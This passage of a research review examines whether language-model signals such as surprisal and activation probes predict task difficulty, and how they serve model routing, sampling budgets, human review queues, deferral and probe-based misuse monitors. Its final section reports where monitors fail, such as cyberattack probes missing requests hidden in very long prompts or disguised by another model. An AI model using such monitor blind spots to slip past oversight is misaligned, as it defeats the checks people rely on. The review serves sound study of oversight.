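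Perhaps people can keep only a few interpretations in mind, while a model can allow for many and is never fully misled. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical structures, limiting how many the models could consider at once to between 1 and 1,000. The predicted effect was largest with a limit of about 2 to 10, but it was still far smaller than the human effect, even when they removed every structure compatible with the correct reading. Looser limits also gave better predictions for ordinary sentences, so no single memory limit would suit both ordinary and misleading sentences.

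They conclude that the theory probably needs a second process, in which the reader goes back and rebuilds the sentence. An earlier eye-tracking study from the same group supports this: surprisal could account for the garden-path effect when readers carried on without looking back, but it greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. A word's probability apparently doesn't capture how hard it is to recover from the misunderstanding that the word exposes.

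### Predicting reading times from inner layers

Surprisal reduces everything a model computes about a word to one number, so some researchers have looked for more information in the activations. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland et al., 2026) trained linear probes on every layer of mGPT, a multilingual model, to predict reading times. The table shows, in squared milliseconds, how much surprisal and the best layer's activations each reduced the average squared error in English compared with a baseline of simple word properties.

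| Text and measure | Surprisal | Activations, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages, first fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Short passages, gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Short passages, total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 |
| Encyclopedia-style, first fixation | 11.1 | 27.7 |
| Encyclopedia-style, gaze duration | 51.0 | 139.9 |
| Encyclopedia-style, total reading time | 605.1 | 914.9 |

The activations did better than surprisal in five of the six comparisons, each time using one of the first five of 24 layers. However, the results varied widely between test folds, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the activations. In other languages, surprisal often did as well or better. For gaze duration in Turkish, surprisal reduced the error by 187, while the probe on the best layer did slightly worse than the baseline.

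Tsipidi and colleagues checked that probes fitted to shuffled reading times did worse, but they lacked the computing power to test untrained networks. Testing untrained networks matters because their activations still encode the input word, and a probe could learn from that alone that some words take longer to read. Riccio and Maturo cite a 2026 study in which untrained networks reproduced much of the fit achieved with trained networks' activations, and larger models did better mostly because they have more activations to fit.

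*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports that meaning-related components of a model's middle layers predict reading times, while randomly chosen components don't. The figures are hard to reconcile with the described method, which adds fifty predictors and compares log-likelihoods on the same data. Fifty unrelated predictors should produce a gain of about 25 by chance. The reported gain for gaze duration is 24.7 with the meaning-related components, and the gain with the random components is only 2.1.

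Riccio and Maturo avoid the problem of many predictors by adding one simple property of each word. They convert the activations at every layer into a next-word prediction, so that each word has a surprisal at each layer, and ask where in the network that surprisal changes:

resolution depth = Σ (depth of step × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Two words can end with the same surprisal but have different resolution depths. For example, a network might have four steps, at depths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If one word's surprisal goes from 12 bits to 6, 4, 3 and 3, the changes are 6, 2, 1 and 0, and its resolution depth is 0.24. If another word's surprisal goes from 12 bits to 12, 11, 9 and 3, most of the change comes late, and its resolution depth is 0.76.

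People took longer to read words with greater depth, and the words after them, than equally surprising words with less depth. Over ten models and eight datasets, depth improved the predictions by 0.00026 per word (p = 0.001), about a fiftieth of the gain from surprisal. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers. They also found no effect in four untrained networks, but they had to use a cruder conversion for these. With that conversion, almost all of the trained networks' gain came from the first step, so the comparison provides little evidence about deeper layers. The gains for GPT-2 and Pythia each depended on a single dataset, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible ones, the average gain was no longer significant (p = 0.37).

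### Surprisal and difficulty probes

Surprisal measures how hard words are to anticipate, which is different from how hard a task is to solve. The questions "Is 8,050 a prime number?" and "Is 8,051 a prime number?" differ only in the number, and the two numbers are about equally unpredictable, so the questions should have nearly the same surprisal. But 8,050 is obviously even, while finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some work. Reading-time evidence therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that models encode how hard people find a problem.

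The surprisal finding does show that a measure of human difficulty taken from a model can get worse as the model improves. Lugoloobi and Russell's difficulty probes instead improved slightly with model size. One possible reason for the difference is that researchers use surprisal as the model produces it and fit little more than how many milliseconds of reading time each bit adds. If training moves the model's expectations away from people's, that fit can't correct for the shift, whereas training a new probe on human labels for each model can. Larger models also give a probe more activations to use, which may improve its predictions even if the models don't represent difficulty better.

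None of these studies compares surprisal with difficulty probes on the same models. The Pythia models would allow this comparison because their developers published versions from throughout training. Researchers could fit a difficulty probe to each version and see whether its accuracy keeps rising after two billion training tokens, when surprisal's fit to human reading times begins to fall. Until someone does this, an overseer who relies on a probe should check it against new human data each time the model changes.

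## Whether the signal helps choose between models and budgets

Routing, or choosing a model for each question, only requires telling questions apart, and Bulut accepts that probes can do this. In published tests, routing with probes greatly reduced the cost of answering mathematics questions with little or no loss of accuracy. But the savings are much smaller when measured against a sensible cheaper model instead of the most expensive one. On familiar kinds of task, routers that use only the question's text do about as well as those that use probes.

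### The routing rule

For each question, the router picks the model with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × cost

The overseer sets λ according to how much accuracy they would give up to save money. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and at a high enough λ it always picks the cheapest model.

Suppose a small model costs 0.1 per question, a large one costs 1, and λ is 0.2:

| Question | Small model: predicted success | Small model: value | Large model: predicted success | Large model: value |
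|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The router sends A to the small model and B to the large one. If the predictions are accurate, this gives an expected 1.70 right answers at a cost of 1.1. Using the large model for both would give an expected 1.75 at a cost of 2.

Switching to the large model is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than λ times the extra cost, which is 0.18 here. A third question might be so hard that the large model raises the chance only from 0.02 to 0.10. The router would use the small model for it, even though it is the hardest of the three. A single difficulty score, such as a measure of how hard humans find a question, doesn't show where the large model would help.

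### Routing mathematics problems with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied this rule to five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each option, a probe predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. The router used each option's average cost on the training problems, so it did not account for some questions needing longer answers than others.

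The probe router was compared with each option used alone, random choice, and an existing router that applies IRT to a text embedding. The comparison also included a perfect router, which has advance information about which options will succeed. The table shows accuracy and total cost on 5,000 MATH problems. The routers' totals include the small cost of reading the prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
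|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B only | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort only | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort only | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort only | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Text-based IRT router | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
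| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

At λ = 0.10, the probe router matched high effort's accuracy for about 70% less money. But using medium effort on every problem saved about as much and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router used high effort on about 1% of problems, so most of its saving came from avoiding high effort, which was rarely worth its price. Compared with medium effort, the router solved about 35 more of the 5,000 problems for 7% more money. The result at λ = 0 is more impressive, because the router was more accurate than any single option and cost a third less than high effort.

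In a simpler test with two options, the router used medium effort only when the probe gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B less than a 60% chance of solving the problem. It matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost. That saving is probably a better indication of what a probe adds than the 70% figure.

The perfect router did even better, at about half the cost of the probe router with λ = 0.10. No real router could fully close this gap, because some of the perfect router's advantage comes from picking options that did well on their five samples by chance.

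On AIME 2025, the probe router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that it cut the cost by 37%, though their dollar figures work out to about 35%. The set has only 30 questions, and high effort solved three that medium effort did not. The router sent 13 questions to medium effort, one to the DeepSeek model and 16 to high effort. Sending 13 randomly chosen questions to medium effort and the rest to high effort would reach the same accuracy about one time in six, at a similar cost. The researchers also tried many values of λ on these questions, which gave the router several chances to match high effort.

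On GSM8K, the probe router did no better than using Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question. Both got 94.5% right, the router for $0.47 and the model alone for $0.43. The router did avoid expensive options such as high effort, which got 94.4% for $2.14, but an overseer could have found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the better choice with a short trial. A perfect router would have reached 97.8%, but the probes weren't accurate enough to find the questions where switching would help.

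### Problems worth sending to a stronger model

To find where a stronger model helps most, Bao and colleagues sorted 200 problems into four bands by population difficulty and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, Gemma and Phi. GPT-5.4 led by 33 percentage points in the hardest band, 46 in the next and 31 in the third, but trailed by 6 in the easiest. The weaker models scored exactly 0% in the hardest band and 100% in the easiest, which suggests that their own results helped define the bands. If so, GPT-5.4 could not have led in the easiest band.

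Bao and colleagues then tested a router that sends a problem to a stronger model only when a weak model's answers to reworded versions of it disagree moderately. The weak model was Qwen3-8B or Phi-4, and the strong one was GPT-5.5. The target was to send 10% or 20% of problems to GPT-5.5. On 280 test questions, the router beat the best alternative in all four combinations of weak model and target, by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points.

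Three of those gains amount to two questions or fewer. In three of the four combinations, picking questions at random was the best alternative, so the other signals tested, such as solution length, were of little use. The exception was Phi-4 with the 20% target, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for random choice. Using token probabilities and solution length to choose a reasoning method for each problem gave slightly lower accuracy than using ordinary step-by-step reasoning for all of them.

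### Routers that read only the text

The text-based router in Lugoloobi and colleagues' comparison was a weak baseline because it sent 94% of MATH problems to the most expensive option. Other text-based routers do much better. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Routing Without Embeddings* that checks for 128 text patterns, which cover features such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation. They chose the patterns using a small model's activations, but the finished router uses only the text.

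Averaged over four benchmarks, the best single model was right 73.50% of the time. A router using the text patterns raised this to 76.43%, and one using Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached 76.41%. A router using word frequencies reached 75.70%, three-quarters of the pattern router's gain. The pattern router takes about 2 milliseconds on a CPU, while a router using a very small language model took almost 20 on a GPU.

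These tests used questions similar to the training questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) found in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* that a router can do well in that case by recognising the type of task and choosing the model that usually does best on it. They then left one type of task at a time out of training, for example all of GSM8K. The table shows accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ, for two large benchmarks.

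| Routing method | RouterBench, text embedding | RouterBench, activations | SPROUT, text embedding | SPROUT, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most similar questions | 0.662 | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Weighted average over task types | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.777 |
| Ridge regression | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.771 |

Always using the best single model scored 0.662 on RouterBench and 0.758 on SPROUT. The first method looks up the 100 most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. When text embeddings were used to measure similarity, it did no better than the single model. Most of the 100 questions came from one other type of task with a similar topic or format, and that type was often a poor guide to which model to use.

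Torti and colleagues tested seven routing methods on RouterBench and SPROUT. Using activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as input improved six of the methods on RouterBench and all seven on SPROUT. But the routing method can matter as much as the input. On RouterBench, a method that took a weighted average over task types did as well with text embeddings as a method that used the 100 most similar questions did with activations.

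*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for activations, including when predicting the success of closed models. The researchers ran each question through an open model and trained a small neural network on its activations to predict which of several other models would answer correctly. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for all 11 models in one pool, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that one model's activations can often predict another's success.

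| Models to choose from | Best single model | Best text-based router | Activation router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models | 65.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

The text-based routers were strong baselines. Varshney and colleagues tried more than 1,300 configurations of them, and the available features included readability scores such as Flesch-Kincaid and average word probabilities from GPT-2 (equivalent to average surprisal). The activation router still did better in all three pools, but it led by only 0.1 points in the mixed pool, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of the questions in that pool were easy enough for all nine models, which left less room for routing to improve results.

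Activations had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions. Varshney and colleagues trained routers without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and then tested them on those questions. The activation router's average AUROC was 0.64, while the text-based routers reached at most 0.55. The activation router's routing accuracy was still 11 points lower than that of a version trained on such questions.

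### Choosing how many answers to sample

A difficulty estimate can also set how much effort one model spends on a question. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most common one, but on easy questions most of the samples are wasted. Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, trained a linear probe to predict how widely a model's answers will spread, measured by their entropy in bits. They then set the number of samples, up to 40, with the formula

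samples = 1 + 39 × (predicted entropy / log₂ 40)

If the probe predicts an entropy of 0, the model answers once. If it predicts 1 bit, such as when the model is split evenly between two answers, the model answers about eight times. If it predicts the maximum of 5.32 bits, where all 40 answers would differ, the model answers 40 times.

*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a probe to separate the easiest MATH problems from the hardest. The model answers once if the probe rates a question as easier than average for its set. Otherwise it keeps sampling until the answers mostly agree. The table compares both methods on Qwen2.5-7B with drawing 40 samples for every question.

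| Questions | Yeom: tokens saved | Yeom: accuracy | Yoon: samples saved | Yoon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.1% | 80.6% → 80.6% | 83.2% | 66.7% → 69.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 13.3% → 16.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% → 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.9% | 20.0% → 16.7% | 34.5% | 16.7% → 13.3% |

Each change on AIME is a difference of one question. Accuracy also held up in most other tests, although Gemma-3-4B lost two points on graduate-level science questions when Yeom and colleagues cut its tokens by 75%.

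Much of the saving doesn't require a probe. Sampling one answer at a time and stopping once enough of them agree saved 58% of the tokens on MATH500 in Yeom and colleagues' test and 72% of the samples in Yoon and colleagues' test. The probe methods used 31% fewer tokens and 41% fewer samples, respectively, than this method. Neither study's main comparison includes a smaller fixed number of samples, such as eight per question, which might preserve most of the accuracy with similar compute.

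Yoon and colleagues set the threshold at the average for each question set, so some AIME questions get a single sample merely because they are easier than other AIME questions. An overseer who receives questions one at a time would also have to estimate the average from earlier ones.

### Choosing tasks or stopping attempts early

An overseer of agents could save money by choosing tasks carefully or by stopping attempts that seem likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these two approaches by replaying recorded attempts at coding tasks. At each step, a policy picked a task, and the replay drew one of that task's recorded attempts at random, subtracted its tokens from the budget and noted whether it solved the task. Solved tasks left the pool, and the score was the number of tasks solved before the token budget ran out.

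One policy ranked each task by another model's success rate on it, divided by the average number of tokens the task took. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 167 tasks under this policy, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 173 under a policy that used its own success rates.

This probably overstates what an overseer would gain. The other model's success rates correlated 0.86 with Qwen's, and the average costs came from Qwen's complete records, which nobody would have in advance. Part of the advantage may come from choosing tasks that cost less rather than tasks that are easier. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, starting with success rates from weaker Llama-3 models was worse than starting with no information (46 tasks compared with 52.5).

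The researchers tested early stopping with a monitor that scored each attempt after five turns. On 250 tasks attempted by Laguna-XS.2, stopping attempts early solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks by difficulty, and no more tasks than taking them in turn. Adding the monitor to the difficulty-based policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, a difference compatible with zero.

They then simulated monitors of known accuracy to see how accurate one must be to help. Adding a monitor to the difficulty-based policy began to help at a within-problem AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help with 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million. One likely reason is that a policy with a small budget uses it mostly on tasks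 that usually succeed, which leaves few failing attempts to stop.

The replay is scored by the number of tasks solved, which favours cheap and easy ones. Someone who needs every task done can't put off the hard ones until the money runs out.

### Automatic selection in ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began to choose a model for each message, which brought routing to a mass audience. OpenAI then added manual modes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to prefer the automatic one (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). Routing did not depend only on difficulty, since Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might also switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025).

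A model can also set its own budget without a router. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to reason before replying, while a separate automatic mode still chose between models.

In 2026 OpenAI gave users more control. The Decoder reports that the company moved the automatic mode into a settings menu, and that many users had found the routing opaque. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the fast default could still switch to a reasoning model for more complex tasks unless the user turned this off. By October, users of GPT-6 set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes automatic extra thinking as a setting in ChatGPT Business. It also describes moving some subscribers to a weaker model when they reach their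 weekly limit for the strongest one, a switch unrelated to difficulty. Developers also choose for themselves, and OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises them on matching the model and reasoning effort to the work.

Neither help page explains how ChatGPT judges complexity or how often it misjudges it. They leave it unclear whether the choice depends on the model's activations, a separate program that reads the text, or the model's own decision.

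## Whether the signal can send hard cases to stronger oversight

Sending a hard question to a better model helps only if that model gets it right. A reviewer can help even when nobody knows the right answer, by spotting an error and holding the answer back before anyone relies on it. But skilled reviewers are scarce, and they miss some errors. Some tasks are also easy for a model to do but hard for a person to check, so an overseer needs to know how hard an answer is to check as well as how likely the model is to fail.

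In simulations, using probes to choose which answers to review has often caught more errors than using the model's own assessment of its answers, for the same number of reviews. Those simulations assume that reviewers notice every error in the answers they check. No published study appears to have sent cases to real reviewers based on an internal signal of task difficulty.

### A budget of 1,000 reviews

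Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks and fails 1,000 of them, and reviewers have time to check 1,000. If they choose at random, they will catch about 100 failures. To see how much a difficulty signal would help, assume that its scores form one bell curve for failures and another of equal width for successes. The AUROC then depends only on d, the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

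AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With an AUROC of 0.78, d is 1.09, and the 1,000 highest scores lie more than 1.46 standard deviations above the mean score of the successes. They include 355 of the 1,000 failures (35.5%) and about 645 of the 9,000 successes (7.2%). With an AUROC of 0.64, d is 0.51 and the reviewers catch about 200 failures.

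| AUROC | Failures caught | Failures released | Failure rate among unreviewed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| 0.64 | 200 | 800 | 8.9% |
| 0.78 | 355 | 645 | 7.2% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes averaged 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort and 0.64 at high effort. With the better signal, reviewers would catch more than three times as many failures but still miss almost two-thirds of the total. Doubling the number of reviews would raise the number of failures caught from 355 to about 540.

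AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a small budget. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that it is tied to the share of failures caught, averaged over every budget from no reviews to reviewing everything:

average share caught = failure rate / 2 + (1 − failure rate) × AUROC

This average is 75% for the signal with an AUROC of 0.78, but when reviewers can check only a tenth of the tasks, the signal sends them just 35.5% of the failures. Two signals with the same AUROC can differ a lot in how many failures they place at the top of the queue, which is the only part reviewers see.

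### Calibration and confident errors

Gulati and Wunder note that only the order of the cases matters when there is one queue and a fixed number of reviews. Calibration matters when the overseer has to decide how many reviews to pay for. If a review costs $10 and an unnoticed failure costs $100, a task is worth reviewing when its chance of failure is above 10%, assuming the reviewer would find the failure. If a signal gives a 5% chance of failure to tasks that actually fail 15% of the time, none of them would be reviewed, however well the signal ranks them. Calibration also matters when different kinds of task share a queue, since a score of 0.3 has to correspond to the same chance of failure for a contract as for a computer program.

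If an overseer reviews answers in order of the model's apparent certainty, starting with the least certain, it will check confident errors last. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common these errors are on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company filings. Wang sampled eight further answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Confident errors made up 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers and almost two-thirds of its errors. They made up 14% of Gemma-2-9B's answers and 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

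Among confident answers, the best single signal from each model's output had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62 for detecting errors. A linear probe on the model's activations for the answer reached 0.70 to 0.77. Some of the probe's performance comes from surface features of the text, since a similar probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.63 in a smaller test over all answers.

### Ranking answers for human review

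Wang then simulated a review queue. The table shows the share of errors among the 20% of answers that each signal ranked as most suspicious. For the self-check, the model saw its own answer and judged whether it was true. The combined output signals also include the probabilities of the answer's tokens. One probe used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and the other used activations from the answer.

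| Model and errors counted | Self-check | Output signals combined | Probe before answer | Probe on answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all errors | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all errors | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all errors | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, confident errors | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident errors | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

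The probe applied before the model answers is the closest published test of a difficulty signal for human review. Across all errors, it did no better than the combined output signals for two of the models and only one point better for the third. But it detected many more of the confident errors, which are the most likely to pass unnoticed. The probe applied to the answer did best overall, though it can detect mistakes in the answer as well as the difficulty of the question.

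Gulati and Wunder tested a much smaller budget of 5%. They had each model judge whether its own solution to a math problem was right, and compared the probability it gave to "yes" with a probe on its activations at that moment. The table shows the share of errors each method caught.

| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Caught by probe | Caught by model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 49% | 26% |
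| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases. Its share in the last row is low only because almost half the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most about 10% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the model's verdict (0.858 against 0.873) but still caught more errors at the 5% budget, though not at 20%.

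Activations don't always add much to signals that are easier to obtain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports how much they raised AUROC over a baseline that used output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. Knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little for the activations to improve.

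A medical system comes closer to real use. Strong, Men and Noble (2024) describe a pilot study of it in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. A classifier trained on a model's activations estimates whether a medical report indicates a disorder, and the system can combine this estimate with the probability the model states in its text. It defers cases near 50% to clinicians, with the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. However, the signal is uncertainty about the diagnosis, which isn't the same as difficulty. A short, clear report may leave out the detail that would settle the question.

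### Tasks that are hard to check

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. By contrast, a model can summarise a 300-page contract in seconds, but a reviewer has to read the contract to be sure that the summary omits nothing important.

In advanced mathematics, checking seems to be easier than solving, at least for models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on all but a few problems, three models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why checking can be harder when a question has many right answers. A model needs to find only one of them, while a checker must be able to judge any answer it is given. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is easy, since one can just have an extra link, but telling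 whether two given networks have the same structure can be much harder.

The difficulty of a problem also affects how much a checker's own ability to solve problems matters. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. The relationship was less regular on easy and hard problems. On the hardest problems, becoming better at solving did little to improve a model's checking until the model was already quite capable.

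Human reviewers have weaknesses too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators had trouble noticing logical contradictions and subtle bias in fluent answers, and often skimmed instead of analysing them. Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* study also found that people often missed models' errors on hard questions. Sorting a queue by difficulty could therefore send reviewers the cases they handle worst. If they noticed only half of the 355 failures from the earlier example, they would stop about 178. If a weaker signal sent them only 200 failures but they noticed 90% of those, they would stop 180.

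Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, build this idea into a formula for ordering reviews:

priority = chance of error × ease of correction × harm / cost of review

They assign an ease of 1 and a harm of 1 to a wrong number in an answer, because a reviewer can correct it from the source table. An answer that overstates the scope of a finding gets an ease of 0.09 and a harm of 2. If review costs are equal, a finding with a 90% chance of being overstated has a priority of 0.16, while a number with a 50% chance of being wrong has a priority of 0.5 and is reviewed first.

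Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong. With 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone and ranking by priority both selected almost only errors. But the evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by priority.

This advantage is partly built in, because the researchers chose the values for ease themselves and judged the outcome by whether an error was of a correctable kind. The priority queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, and in one detailed breakdown it included none of the overstated findings. A reviewer who can't correct a misleading answer can still withhold it, but the test doesn't count that as a success. The right ordering depends on whether reviewers are meant to repair answers or to stop bad ones.

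### Predicting where reviewers will err

The probes' greater accuracy on human difficulty might help overseers find cases that reviewers are likely to get wrong, though it is little help in finding the model's failures. An overseer could use one probe to estimate the model's chance of failure and another to estimate how hard a person would find the case. Cases that score high on both could go to a specialist or to two reviewers working separately. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal.

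Signals in models' outputs give some indirect support for sending hard cases to stronger oversight. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagreed with human coders, and with one another, mostly on texts that also divided the coders. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that, on a set of news sentences labelled for bias, people agreed more on texts where a model concentrated its probability on a few labels, though the pattern was weaker for one of the three models. Both results concern disagreement, which may reflect an ambiguous text rather than a reviewer's mistake.

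The existing human-difficulty probes may also be poorly suited to predicting which errors reviewers will miss, because they are trained on how hard people find problems to solve. An overseer could get better labels by adding known errors to the review queue and recording which ones reviewers miss, then train a probe on those labels to predict misses in other cases.

### Deferral and escalation

The idea of letting a system decline a case predates language models. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. *Learning to defer* trains a rule for dividing cases between a model and a human expert. The rule also accounts for how well the expert is likely to do, since deferring gains nothing if both would probably fail.

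Sending hard cases to a human expert requires a realistic estimate of that expert's reliability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most earlier work assumes human reliability is fixed, although fatigue and bias change how well people perform, including in radiology and aviation. Its method adjusts its decisions using the expert's recent successes and failures. A reviewer who has worked through hundreds of hard cases in a row may judge the next one less reliably than they would have in the morning.

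The reason for escalating a case also matters. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system for moderating online content in which a second predictor uses the model's output probabilities to decide when to involve a person. The model can answer "yes" or "no", or it can report that the evidence is inconclusive or that the definition is unclear. An unclear definition requires someone who can interpret the policy, and a more capable model may not help with that.

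Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a statistical guarantee for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap judge goes first, and a case moves to a stronger one if the first is unsure. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The overseer chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and the method finds a confidence threshold, λ, for which

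P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, checking each threshold against cases people have already judged. Suppose α is 10% and 200 of those cases are above the current threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 6%, and the true rate is below about 9% with 90% confidence, so the threshold can go lower. With 16 disagreements, the upper limit would be about 11%, and the method would go back to the previous threshold.

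With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, this method gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits. With the guarantee, people therefore have to judge 44% of cases instead of about 10%. The guarantee applies only to new cases that resemble the calibration set, and only on average, so agreement could be much lower on a small group of hard cases.

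Jung and colleagues' signal detects whether people would share the judge's preference, so a low score can mean that tastes differ rather than that the comparison is difficult. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a stronger model that receives an escalated case may overlook the error it was supposed to catch.

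### Cheap probes before a costlier monitor

Companies already use probes as a first stage of oversight, though to detect misuse rather than difficulty. A probe uses little enough compute to check every conversation, and it sends a small share to a slower, more accurate monitor.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's actions or answers could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was above 0.91, and they used roughly a millionth as much compute as medium-sized language models that performed about as well. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model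 monitor. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases that their probe gave middling scores to a language model, then averaged the two scores. Combined with the probe, one such model performed as well when it reviewed 40% of the cases as it did alone on all of them. The researchers suggest human review as a possible second stage but did not test it. The probe also made mistakes, such as flagging a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, apparently because of the word "emergency".

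*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public version of Gemini. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows an average error rate that gives heavy weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, and the share of attacks missed in two harder conditions.

| Detector | Weighted error | Missed in very long prompts | Missed when disguised by another model |
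|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 99% | 48% |
| Redesigned probe | 2.6% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6% | 21% |

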